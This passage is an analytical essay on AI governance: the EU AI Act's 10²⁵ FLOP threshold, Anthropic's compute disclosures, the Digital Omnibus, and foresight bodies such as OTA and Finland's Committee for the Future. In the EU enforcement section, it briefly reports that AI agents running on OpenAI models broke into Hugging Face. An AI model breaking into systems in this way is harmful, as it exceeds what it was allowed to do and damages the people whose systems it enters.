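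A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a piece of text) it learns from. Two of the six are for making a prediction and four for correcting the parameters afterwards. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

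That is nearly four times the threshold, and it matches the Austrian regulator's estimate in Digital Magazin's *Neu: GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

Computing power was a sensible measure when the legislators chose it. Developers can estimate roughly how much they will use before training starts, so they know in advance which rules will apply. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says that pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, then used 90 to 99 per cent of the total computing power, and that using more for pretraining reliably produced a more capable model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a computing-power threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, and updating it as the technology changes. The act largely follows this advice on paper, since its threshold creates a presumption that evidence can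 overturn.

### Testing the threshold on Anthropic's models

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these were the most capable models available at the time, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for safety duties, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so their laws could miss some of the world's best models.

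The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is ten times lower than the 10²⁶ threshold and has held up better. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June to use 10²⁵. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects this to bring more Claude models under regulation, which suggests that some of them fall between the two thresholds. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals and would be affected more by the change. That makes the advice more credible, though the claim of greater efficiency also flatters the company.

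Anthropic has not published a figure for each model. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, one commenter guesses that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations and that some of its Opus models used less. If so, both thresholds still cover the strongest models, but the American one misses others close behind them.

The EU's margin is likely to shrink as training becomes more efficient. If a given level of ability takes C operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a developer can reach that level from below the EU threshold after

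t = log(C / 10²⁵) / log(g) years.

If the computation needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations falls threefold each year, a developer could match it without crossing the threshold after 2.1 years, by early 2029. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, this would take 1.3 years, and a developer could do it by early 2028.

The threshold will also cover a growing number of models that are no longer remarkable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. No single threshold can solve both problems, because raising it would reduce the workload but exempt more of the efficient models, and lowering it would do the opposite.

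Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, anticipated the difficulty in January 2025, when companies were starting to improve models by letting them reason for longer before answering. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining than GPT-4.5. The act counts all the computing that goes into a model before release, including training after pretraining, so this shift does not by itself make the threshold ineffective. But the act does not count the computing a model uses once customers have it.

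Other measures also have faults. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies set limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss.

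Kaplan would combine several measurements, including a model's ability after all its training and how much AI contributes to developing the next model. The index is Anthropic's own, and it tests rival models under somewhat different conditions, so a regulator would need an independent version. The AI Act already allows for one, because the Commission may add benchmarks to the rules on systemic risk.

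### Ways to update the act

Under a delegated act, the Commission changes a specified part of a law by itself, and Parliament or the Council then has three months to object. The AI Act grants this power over the threshold and the list of high-risk uses, and it has several other means of revision:

| Means | What it can change | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on systemic risk | The 10²⁵ threshold, and the benchmarks beside it | None by July 2026 |
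| Delegated act on high-risk uses | Uses within eight listed areas, such as education and employment | None by July 2026 |
| Yearly review | Nothing directly, but can prompt changes to the bans and the high-risk list | Legislators referred to it when they added bans in 2026 |
| Four-yearly reviews | Nothing directly, but can prompt new areas or wider changes | First ones due in 2028 and 2029 |
| Code of practice | Detailed guidance for developers of general-purpose models | Published in July 2025 |
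| Ordinary legislation | Anything | The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 |

The entries for delegated acts are inferred from Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), which describes the Omnibus as the first formal amendments since the act's adoption. The Commission therefore had not changed the threshold in its first two years, although the act directs it to take account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. It may have been right to wait while 10²⁵ still identified the leading models. But the act sets no trigger, comparable to the sea levels in Dutch flood planning, that would oblige the Commission to change the threshold.

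The first full evaluation of the act is due five years after it took effect, nearly as long as the Dutch six-year cycle. The review can correct how the act works in practice, but it will come too late to respond to any particular model.

The code of practice has adapted most easily. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies and others, and they can revise it without a vote in Parliament. Following it is voluntary but gives a company a ready way to show that it meets its legal duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date, the Commission had still not asked for formal technical standards for general-purpose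 models by October 2026. Only such standards would give companies a legal presumption that they comply.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules rely on formal standards, because most companies need a technical document that defines "accurate" or "well governed" data. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. Many member states were also late in setting up authorities to supervise companies.

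In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules, and legislators agreed the following summer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

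The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, more power over systems that developers build on their own models. At Parliament's insistence, it banned AI systems for making images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban, but such tools had spread since the act became law.

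The timetable looks slow beside the models that companies released over the same years:

| Date | Step in the law | Models of the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | GPT-3 (2020) |
| December 2022 | Council's position | ChatGPT (November 2022) |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | GPT-4 and the first Claude (March 2023) |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), Llama 3.1 405B (July) |
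| February 2025 | First bans apply | DeepSeek R1 (January) |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | GPT-5 (August) |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus | Claude Opus 4.5 (November) |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce the model rules | Claude Mythos Preview (April), Fable 5 (June) |
| December 2026 | New bans apply | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
| December 2027 | Main high-risk duties apply | Not yet known |
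| August 2028 | High-risk duties for products apply | Not yet known |

The first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only gained time. Her main complaint is that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline does not reduce those demands.

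### Overtaken, or revised in time?

The argument that technology overtook the act is strongest for the high-risk rules, although slow preparation caused their delay. By the time they apply, an employer may well rank applicants with a general assistant instead of a dedicated program. That employer can then become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it has little hope of fulfilling. Developers of general-purpose models must now share information with companies that build on them, which helps but does not fully solve the problem that GPT-3 posed in 2021.

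Mondaq's article on large models argues the opposite, that the act's drafters designed it for rapid progress by separating risky uses from powerful models. This describes the current act, but the 2021 proposal lacked that separation, and none of the act's built-in means of revision produced it. Legislators added it because ChatGPT arrived before they had finished. If they had passed the act early in 2022, the Council's exemption for general-purpose systems might have become law. The Commission could not have fixed that with a delegated act, which can change a number or extend a list but can't create duties for a new category of technology.

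Legislators were therefore able to adapt the act to one large step towards more general AI through ordinary legislation, helped by lucky timing. The act's built-in means of revision can probably handle improved versions of today's models. A further step, such as AI systems that largely develop their own successors, might require another new chapter. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is fast for the EU, but it mostly postponed duties, and a fixed deadline pushed legislators to agree. New duties for powerful companies would meet more resistance, as they did in November 2023.

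The EU also controls little of the technology, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Its power comes from its market. Since August the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days before these powers took effect, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. A European association of small technology companies complained of Europe's silence. The Commission did send questions about safety to more than 30 companies in late August, and was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Fines could bring American retaliation, which Trump threatened when Brussels penalised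 Google under a different law.

The EU regulates AI through its market, so its power is weakest over models that companies never release there. Anthropic has disclosed an internal model from November 2026 that scores 186 on its index, compared with 179 for Fable 5.2, the best model it sells. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that unreleased models may still fall under the act. The act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal work only if that work isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. Writing the code for the next commercial model could count as essential, though a company could dispute that. The first general AI may well be used for this work in its early months.

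## Government foresight bodies and an attempt to plan to 2050

China's 2017 AI plan and the European Commission's 2021 proposal both missed the rise of large language models. In the same period, the Millennium Project, a Washington think tank with volunteer groups in dozens of countries, tried to get governments to plan for the whole transition from narrow to general AI, through 2050. The experts it consulted on government policy gave their highest rating to an independent national agency that would forecast and assess technology. The United States, Finland and Singapore had already tried something similar, with mixed results.

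### Three scenarios and 93 proposals

The Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019) is a work of foresight, the organised study of possible futures to inform decisions rather than predict one outcome. More than 300 specialists first advised on what to cover. Jerome Glenn, who runs the organisation, wrote three scenarios of the world in 2050, and some 450 people commented on drafts. Participants in about 30 workshops in some 20 countries, including the United States, Germany and South Korea, then used the scenarios to suggest more than 250 actions. A workshop in China was still under discussion.

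The organisers condensed the suggestions into 93 actions and sent them to five expert panels. Each panel used a "Real-Time Delphi", an online questionnaire in which people can see how the group is answering and return to change their own ratings.

General AI arrives in the 2030s in all three scenarios, which differ mainly in how well governments prepare for it. In the best one, governments work out early how to phase in a basic income for everyone, and most people end up working for themselves. In the middle one, some governments plan and others don't, and a billion of the world's six billion workers are unemployed or between jobs. In the worst one, that number is two billion, and leaders eventually write strategies that their successors ignore.

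That last detail describes the problem of planning across governments well. But Glenn built the link between planning and good outcomes into the scenarios, so they aren't evidence that planning works.

### What the panels recommended

The Millennium Project's *Results from the Real-Time Delphi on government actions to address issues* (2018) gives the ratings of the government panel, which had 121 members from 43 countries. They scored 22 actions from 1 to 10, for how effective each would be by 2050 and how feasible it was. A separate science panel rated some similar ideas:

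| Action | Panel | Effectiveness | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| National agency to forecast and assess technology | Government | 7.12 | 6.51 |
| Lifelong learning, with forecasts of the skills needed | Government | 7.11 | 6.15 |
| Enforced international standards for narrow and general AI | Government | 6.72 | 5.62 |
| Indicators of whether the country is on a good path | Government | 6.65 | 6.18 |
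| Tax on robots | Government | 5.84 | 5.80 |
| Alternative roadmaps to general AI, with likely effects by year | Science | 7.13 | 6.30 |
| Standards for the transition from narrow to general AI | Science | 7.08 | 5.83 |
| Office for technology assessment | Science | 6.98 | 6.66 |

The agency's first place means less than it seems to. It beat the runner-up by 0.01 points. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, an average of 121 ratings would have a margin of error of about

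2 × 2 / √121 ≈ 0.36 points,

and eight other actions scored within that distance of the agency. The science panel put a very similar office joint ninth out of 15. The project also recruited many futurists, who could be expected to like an agency that hires people like them. Few of the experts came from governments, which would have to set the agency up. In three of the five panels, government employees made up between 6 and 11 per cent of the members.

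Some of the panellists' comments are more useful than the scores. Supporters wanted the agency to have guaranteed long-term funding and a formal role in commenting on technology policy. Sceptics expected politicians to ignore it, or companies to lobby it as soon as it had any influence.

The panel considered AI standards less practical, giving only three of the 22 actions a lower score for feasibility. One member expected that by 2050 people would know enough about general AI to write the rules, but that it would be "a bit late by then", which is the Collingridge dilemma again. Another thought it might take a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima to make countries cooperate.

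The Millennium Project (2019) says it shared the results with government departments in more than 50 countries. No government is known to have adopted a strategy because of them. The closest thing to official support came later, when the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body, helped pay for the first phase of a follow-up study, according to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026). After ChatGPT's release, governments set up units to test AI models, such as CAISI in the United States, but they did so independently of The Millennium Project's work.

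### The report to the United Nations

In September 2024, the Millennium Project also sent the incoming president of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly an open letter with 230 signatures, according to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* (2024). Glenn then chaired a panel of nine experts for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents. The blogger dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, compares the council to the British House of Lords, although the Lords can delay laws and the council can only give advice.

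The panel included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. It warned that general AI could arrive within the decade and asked for a special session of the General Assembly on the subject. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) also proposes an observatory to track progress, a system for certifying that general AI is safe, and possibly a UN convention and agency. The panel submitted its report to the Assembly's president in May 2025.

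Three months later, the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on how to govern it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* traces the mandate for the UN's work on AI governance to agreements that member states made in 2024, so these steps may not have been a response.

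The report made slow progress. Glenn mentions in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* that it came up at a dinner for the General Assembly's new president. In March 2026, ten months after the UN received the report, more than 30 people, including Glenn, signed the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, asking the UN to distribute the report to its member states.

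In May, Glenn was still looking for governments to request the special session (Glenn 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence*). He also quoted Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, as saying that the panel had no working group on general AI and that most members worried more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power. Resistance to more hypothetical risks came from ordinary academics as well as from members with ties to industry.

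Interest in AI at the UN then grew quickly. Donmez's *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (2026) reports that representatives of 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in July. In September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most advanced models, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts 128 speeches that mentioned AI in the Assembly's general debate, compared with five speakers four years earlier. It places the Council's meeting in the context of recent incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Like the Dutch before this century, governments responded mainly to harm that had already happened. The American representative told the Council that such talks must not "drift toward global governance", so the proposed agency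 remains a distant prospect.

In August, the Millennium Project (2026) announced five new scenarios for the governance of general AI by 2035 instead of 2050. It is now surveying experts on how general AI will affect society by 2035. Di Berardo (2026) says in *Deadline extended* that the results will again go to national workshops.

### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Of the three real bodies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came closest to the agency the government panel wanted. Congress created it in 1972 to learn early about the good and bad effects of new technologies, without depending on the president's agencies for advice. Its board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and decided which requests from congressional committees to accept. By the 1990s OTA had about 200 staff and cost about $22 million a year. Large studies often took one to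 two years. The staff consulted companies, academics and campaigners, then set out several options for Congress and left the choice to its members.

OTA's work on lie detectors is a good example of its influence. In 1983 it reviewed the research and found very little evidence that the tests could reliably screen employees or job applicants. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them. Trade unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned for the ban, so OTA doesn't deserve all the credit, but it gave members of Congress evidence that neither side had paid for.

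This independence also made OTA enemies. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, on President Reagan's plan to shield the country from Soviet missiles. Carter thought the chance of a near-perfect shield was too remote to base policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA had outside experts check it and stood by it.

In 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising to cut congressional staff. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an easy target because few voters had heard of it and its reports often arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform. Some Republicans tried to save it, but Congress stopped funding it and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it. A board balanced between the parties had kept OTA credible for two decades, but the board couldn't protect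 a budget that Congress had to renew every year. Congress's audit office has since taken over some of OTA's work, and several European parliaments still have offices modelled on it.

### Finland's Committee for the Future

The Finnish parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. The committee has 17 of the parliament's 200 members, from both government and opposition parties, and only a few staff. Once each four-year term, the government has to send parliament a report on the country's long-term future. The committee drafts parliament's reply and otherwise mostly chooses its own subjects. It seldom deals with bills and has no money to hand out.

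In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, members of the committee held a hearing where they questioned GPT-3. One expert on the Millennium Project's panel praised a method the committee has used since 2013 to assess emerging technologies. But it is hard to name a law or budget that the hearing or the method changed.

The committee's clearest effect is on its members. Jyrki Katainen, for example, chaired it before he became finance minister and then prime minister. The government panel rated training for politicians at 6.93, slightly below its rating for the forecasting agency, and the Finnish committee provides some of that training at very little cost.

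The Millennium Project's panellists attributed the committee's continuity to its mix of parties, and thought that having no money to allocate protected it from lobbying. They are probably right about why it has lasted. Because the committee can't block bills or move money, ministers also have little reason to close it or to follow its suggestions. Its strongest feature is the government's duty to report, because every government has to set out its long-term expectations and hear parliament's response.

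### Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures

Singapore puts its foresight unit much closer to the people who make decisions. Its defence ministry began using scenarios in the 1980s, and the prime minister's office followed in the 1990s. The government founded the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009, and since 2015 the centre has belonged to the Strategy Group in the prime minister's office, which coordinates plans across ministries. Its small staff look for issues that no ministry is watching, try out new methods and train other officials. They also help write national scenarios, which ministries can use in their own planning.

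Officials can therefore take a warning straight to the people who can act on it, whereas OTA's staff had to go through a congressional committee. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the warnings change much. Most accounts of the centre's influence come from people who have run Singapore's foresight work, and ministries seldom publish what they did differently because of a scenario. OTA's reports were public, so anyone could compare them with what Congress later did.

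The centre has also been easier to sustain than the other two bodies because the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so no incoming government has had to decide whether to keep a unit that its opponents created. A country where power changes hands could also place such a unit close to the prime minister, but the next prime minister might then associate it with the previous government.

### The record of long-range forecasts

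How useful such bodies are depends partly on how well anyone can forecast decades ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 political and economic experts over nearly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than chance on average, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Most of their forecasts looked only a few years ahead.

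Tetlock and colleagues (2023) tested much longer forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997 they had asked people how likely certain changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage.

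Long-range forecasting can therefore work in some cases, but the result is only weak evidence that it would work for AI. A nuclear weapons programme takes many years and needs large facilities that outsiders can often detect. AI changes faster, and much of the evidence about it is inside private companies.

Forecasts of technology may be more accurate than forecasts of politics. Two researchers at the US Army's laboratory, Kott and Perconti (2018), checked predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. But a planner also needs to know what people will do with a technology, which is closer to the questions Tetlock's experts found hard.

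The scenarios in the Millennium Project's *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018) show the same difficulty, although Glenn did not write them as predictions. In them, narrow AI becomes widespread around 2025 and surprises many people with its speed, which was roughly right. In the worst scenario, world unemployment passes 15 to 20 per cent in the early 2020s. It actually stayed below 7 per cent, even during the pandemic.

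Long forecasts are also hard to learn from. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within 25 years is

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22 per cent.

If the risk of an event is 2 per cent a year, the chance that it happens within 25 years is about 40 per cent. Two forecasters could disagree by a factor of two about the yearly risk, wait 25 years, and still not know who was right, because the event may well not happen in either case. OTA existed for only 23 years, so it closed before anyone could have checked a 25-year forecast made on the day Congress created it.

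A foresight body could partly avoid this problem by also publishing many forecasts for the next year or two, with probabilities, and scoring them afterwards. Ministers would then learn whose judgement to trust on which subjects, though someone who forecasts next year well may be no better than others at forecasting 2050. None of the three bodies made this its main work. OTA gave Congress options, the Finnish committee responds to the government's report, and Singapore's centre works largely with scenarios, which usually have no probabilities.

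## Which institutional features kept plans alive and useful

A feature that keeps a plan alive doesn't always make it useful. The table gives short answers to the four questions for each case:

| Case | Did it last? | Could it change course? | Did the state control the means? | Did it achieve its aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | Yes, for its full term | Its methods, but not its goal | Its own machines, but not the market | Technically, but almost nobody used the result |
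| US Strategic Computing | The budget did, the goal didn't | Often, with little review | Partly | No |
| French reactors since 1974 | Yes, through a change of ruling party | Slowly | Yes | Yes for electricity, partly for oil |
| Dutch flood protection | Yes, since the 1950s | Yes, now on a schedule | Mostly | So far, though works run late |
| British carbon budgets | Since 2008, now under threat | Policies easily, targets only upwards | Partly, mainly in electricity | So far |
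| China's AI plans | Since 2017 | Yes, through new plans | Not over advanced chips | Industry target met, by official figures |
| US AI strategy since 2016 | Parts of it | Often, by reversal | Partly, through export law | Too early to judge |
| EU AI Act | Since 2024 | Yes, through new legislation | Only through its market | Too early to judge |
| Foresight bodies | Two of three | Yes, they can take up new subjects | No, they only advise | Hard to trace |

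The Dutch come closest to doing well in every column. In the other cases, the results in the first and last columns often differ. The Fifth Generation project kept its goal to the end, and this was part of what went wrong. To explain a plan's success, a feature must therefore have helped the plan both to last and to achieve something.

### Why governments accept costs now

A plan can last only if some government first agrees to pay for it. *Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs, 2011) describes three obstacles to this: voters may punish the government for the cost, the benefits are uncertain, and the groups that would have to pay may be strong enough to stop the plan.

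Pension reforms show how those groups behave. Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, argues that employers' associations and trade unions look much further ahead than most voters, but would rather pass a future cost to somebody else than pay now to reduce it. In the mid-1980s Margaret Thatcher's government proposed to replace Britain's earnings-related state pension with private savings. This would have saved £26 billion a year by 2033, but it would have immediately added 3 percentage points to the payroll taxes of firms with their own pension schemes. Employers objected. Cutting future pensions was an easier option for them, because Thatcher's large majority let her ignore the unions. The government made deep cuts to future pensions in 1986, which cost very little in the short run.

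American employers could not do this in 1977. They wanted lower benefits, the left wanted money from general taxation, and each side had enough allies in Congress to block the other. With the pension system close to running out of money, both accepted what was then the country's largest peacetime tax increase, meant to build up a reserve for later retirees. Canada did much the same in 1998 without an immediate crisis. Its two largest provinces wanted opposite reforms, and each had the power to veto a reform. They agreed to raise contributions from 5.6 to 9.9 per cent of earnings within about six years, because the rate would otherwise have had to reach 14.2 per cent by 2030.

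Jacobs concludes that politicians will invest in the long term only if they have some protection from voters and cannot push the cost onto a weaker group. He argues that the second condition is more likely to hold where power is dispersed, which contradicts the common belief that a strong central government plans best.

It works only if everyone who can block a decision also fears what will happen without one. Both sides are hurt if a pension fund runs out of money, but a coal company may be happy if nothing changes. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on what makes climate policy last, cites evidence that countries with more veto points (bodies able to block a law) adopt fewer climate policies. The same veto points can protect a policy once it exists, as when Germany's upper house stopped cuts to renewable energy subsidies in 2012.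 Jacobs says that his theory explains why governments make long-term investments, and that why they keep them going needs a separate explanation.

### Insulation from politics and cross-party support

Politicians who don't fear the next election can make unpopular decisions. Campos and colleagues report that after the oil shocks of the 1970s, countries with proportional representation and strong welfare states kept fuel taxes high, while countries where one party usually governs alone let them fall by 20 to 40 per cent in real terms over the next decade. Coalition partners can share the blame for a tax, which probably explains part of the difference. But the taxes survived only where trade unions supported them or stayed neutral. *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* also finds that proportional elections work better alongside regular talks between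 the state and industry, because governments can use the talks to compensate the losers.

The French reactor programme is the clearest example of both the benefits and the risks of insulation. Its officials built reactors quickly, then built too many. Insulation gives planners more freedom but doesn't ensure that they use it well.

Independence from politics doesn't by itself reassure the public either. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, ran three online experiments with representative samples of Americans. In one, people read about a small rise in petrol tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher if local governments or the army's engineers would manage the money than if Congress would. In the other two experiments, handing budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to raise support. People seem to trust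 particular institutions they know.

While it lasts, cross-party support protects a plan from elections better than insulation does. The British consensus on climate change held for 17 years. But France's programme survived Mitterrand's election without such a consensus, and a board balanced between the parties couldn't save the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Parties that agree on a goal can also disagree about the means, as the changing American rules on chip exports show. The pension cases suggest that support is firmer when each party has given something up for a deal than when both simply like the idea, because reopening the deal would risk what each party gained.

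### Laws, protected money and watchdogs

Putting a plan into law makes it slower and more embarrassing for a government to back away from it. This is most useful where private firms have to spend their own money first, as a study of American electricity companies shows. Once a company has built a power station, its regulator can cut the return the company may earn on it, and companies that expect this build too little. The study estimates, according to Campos and colleagues, that companies would eventually hold 59 per cent more capital if regulators could make a binding promise. The figure comes from an economic model, because no regulator has made such a promise. The same reasoning applies to anyone building a wind farm or a chip factory.

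There are also strong cases against relying on laws to keep plans alive. France built its reactors without a law that bound later governments. OTA's founding law is still in force, although the office closed in 1995. On average, laws also seem to achieve rather little. In cross-country data that Campos and colleagues cite, climate legislation cut emissions by 0.78 per cent in the short run and 1.79 per cent in the long run. They conclude that commitment devices make a policy harder to abandon but can't stop a government that is willing to accept the consequences.

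Plans have tended to last longer when their funding was protected. Under the American CHIPS Act, the factory subsidies fared much better than the research programmes that needed new money every year. Jacobs and Matthews found that putting a tax into a dedicated account also made people more willing to pay for policies ranging from environmental protection to border control.

The Fifth Generation project got its money every year without a protected fund, and Strategic Computing kept its budget after dropping its goal. Money also keeps bad plans going. For example, France's failed breeder reactor, Superphénix, would have closed sooner if EDF had found it harder to borrow. A protected fund is therefore better suited to a purpose that will still make sense in 30 years, such as keeping out the sea, than to a particular machine.

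When secure funding stops planners from questioning their plan, an independent watchdog can question it. A watchdog can also protect a plan, as Britain's Climate Change Committee did when it helped save the fourth carbon budget. France had no comparable body when it ordered its reactors and still got its electricity, so a plan can evidently succeed without a watchdog if its planners are right. A watchdog is also of little use if nobody has to respond to it, as was the case with the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The British and Dutch laws require ministers to respond, and this duty probably matters as much as the watchdog's independence.

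Other countries can't simply copy such arrangements. Campos and colleagues cite research on Ireland and Finland, which tried to reproduce the British act and got different and disappointing results because their civil services worked differently.

### Owners, staff and ties to industry

Someone has to feel responsible for a plan. Campos and colleagues report on a study of 169 countries between 2000 and 2021 that compared emissions before and after governments created a climate ministry. Over the five years after a ministry was created, emissions per person were a cumulative 1.06 tonnes of carbon dioxide lower. This is one of the few results in the field that doesn't rest on simple comparisons between countries. But a new ministry made a measurable difference only in states that already had capable administrations.

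So a plan's owner needs technical staff. France and the Netherlands had such staff before a crisis made their plans urgent, while Strategic Computing kept losing its managers. Ownership also has a drawback, because an organisation created to build something will look for reasons to keep building it, as ICOT did with its special processors and EDF did with its reactors.

*Embedded Autonomy* (Evans 1995) compares the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea to examine how close these officials should be to industry. Evans, a sociologist, argues that they must be both autonomous and embedded, which is hard to achieve. The state makes officials autonomous by hiring them on merit and offering them long careers, so that they can refuse an industry's requests. To be embedded, they also need regular contact with firms, through which they learn what the firms can do and adjust their goals.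 Officials without this contact don't know enough to help, and those who have it but lack autonomy end up serving the firms' interests.

South Korea came closest to this combination. Its communications ministry, a public research institute and the large business groups worked together, and by the late 1980s the country was one of the world's biggest chip producers. India's electronics department had weaker ties to firms and less success with them.

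The statistical evidence for the autonomous half of the argument has weakened over time. Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, found that developing countries with merit-based civil services had grown much faster between 1970 and 1990, and *Bureaucratic Effects* found a similar link with falling poverty in 29 countries. Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell (2020), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, used data going back to 1789 for some countries and concluded that earlier comparisons had vastly overstated the link, and that any effect may be short-term and stronger in recent decades.

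MITI, the ministry behind the Fifth Generation project, is a difficult case for Evans. It had elite officials and was deeply embedded in industry, with ICOT's engineers on loan from the companies that were supposed to benefit, yet it still backed the wrong kind of computer. The likely reason is that Japan was no longer catching up, as Korea was and as Japan had been before 1980. Korean firms could tell officials how to make products that already existed abroad, but no firm could tell MITI what computers would look like in 1992.

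Close ties can also slow a necessary change. German unions and coal companies took part in the government's planning for the end of coal power. According to Campos and colleagues, the unions obtained €40 billion and a deadline as late as 2038, while Britain closed its coal plants quickly because the industry had few ways left to resist. In AI, the people with the relevant knowledge often have conflicts of interest. Collin Burns's four days as director of CAISI show how hard it is to find experts without them.

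### Scheduled revision

The cases only partly support the idea that regular reviews help keep a plan useful. ICOT's planning between stages never led it to question the machine it was building. The Dutch redesigned the Eastern Scheldt dam, and China launched AI Plus, without waiting for a scheduled review.

Reviews seem to work when the plan's goal is a result, such as safety from floods, rather than a product. The EU's climate policy has goals of this kind. Campos and colleagues cite a finding that 81 per cent of the climate measures the EU has adopted since 1992 are still in force, because officials keep adjusting and recombining them while the long-term targets stay the same. That percentage is a generous measure of success, since a directive can remain in force without doing much.

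Campos and colleagues also discuss the idea that good institutions are mainly those that learn, by trying a policy, collecting the results and revising it. They find little hard evidence for this so far. The idea is plausible, but researchers have not yet measured how well a government learns, let alone compared countries.

### Proposals for institutions that represent the future

Philosophers have proposed more ambitious changes. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, start from the view that people who will live in later centuries matter as much as people alive today and vastly outnumber them. They blame short-sighted policy on poor information, weak motivation and badly designed institutions, and they propose four reforms:

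- Research institutes inside government would choose their own subjects and publish regular reports on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies.
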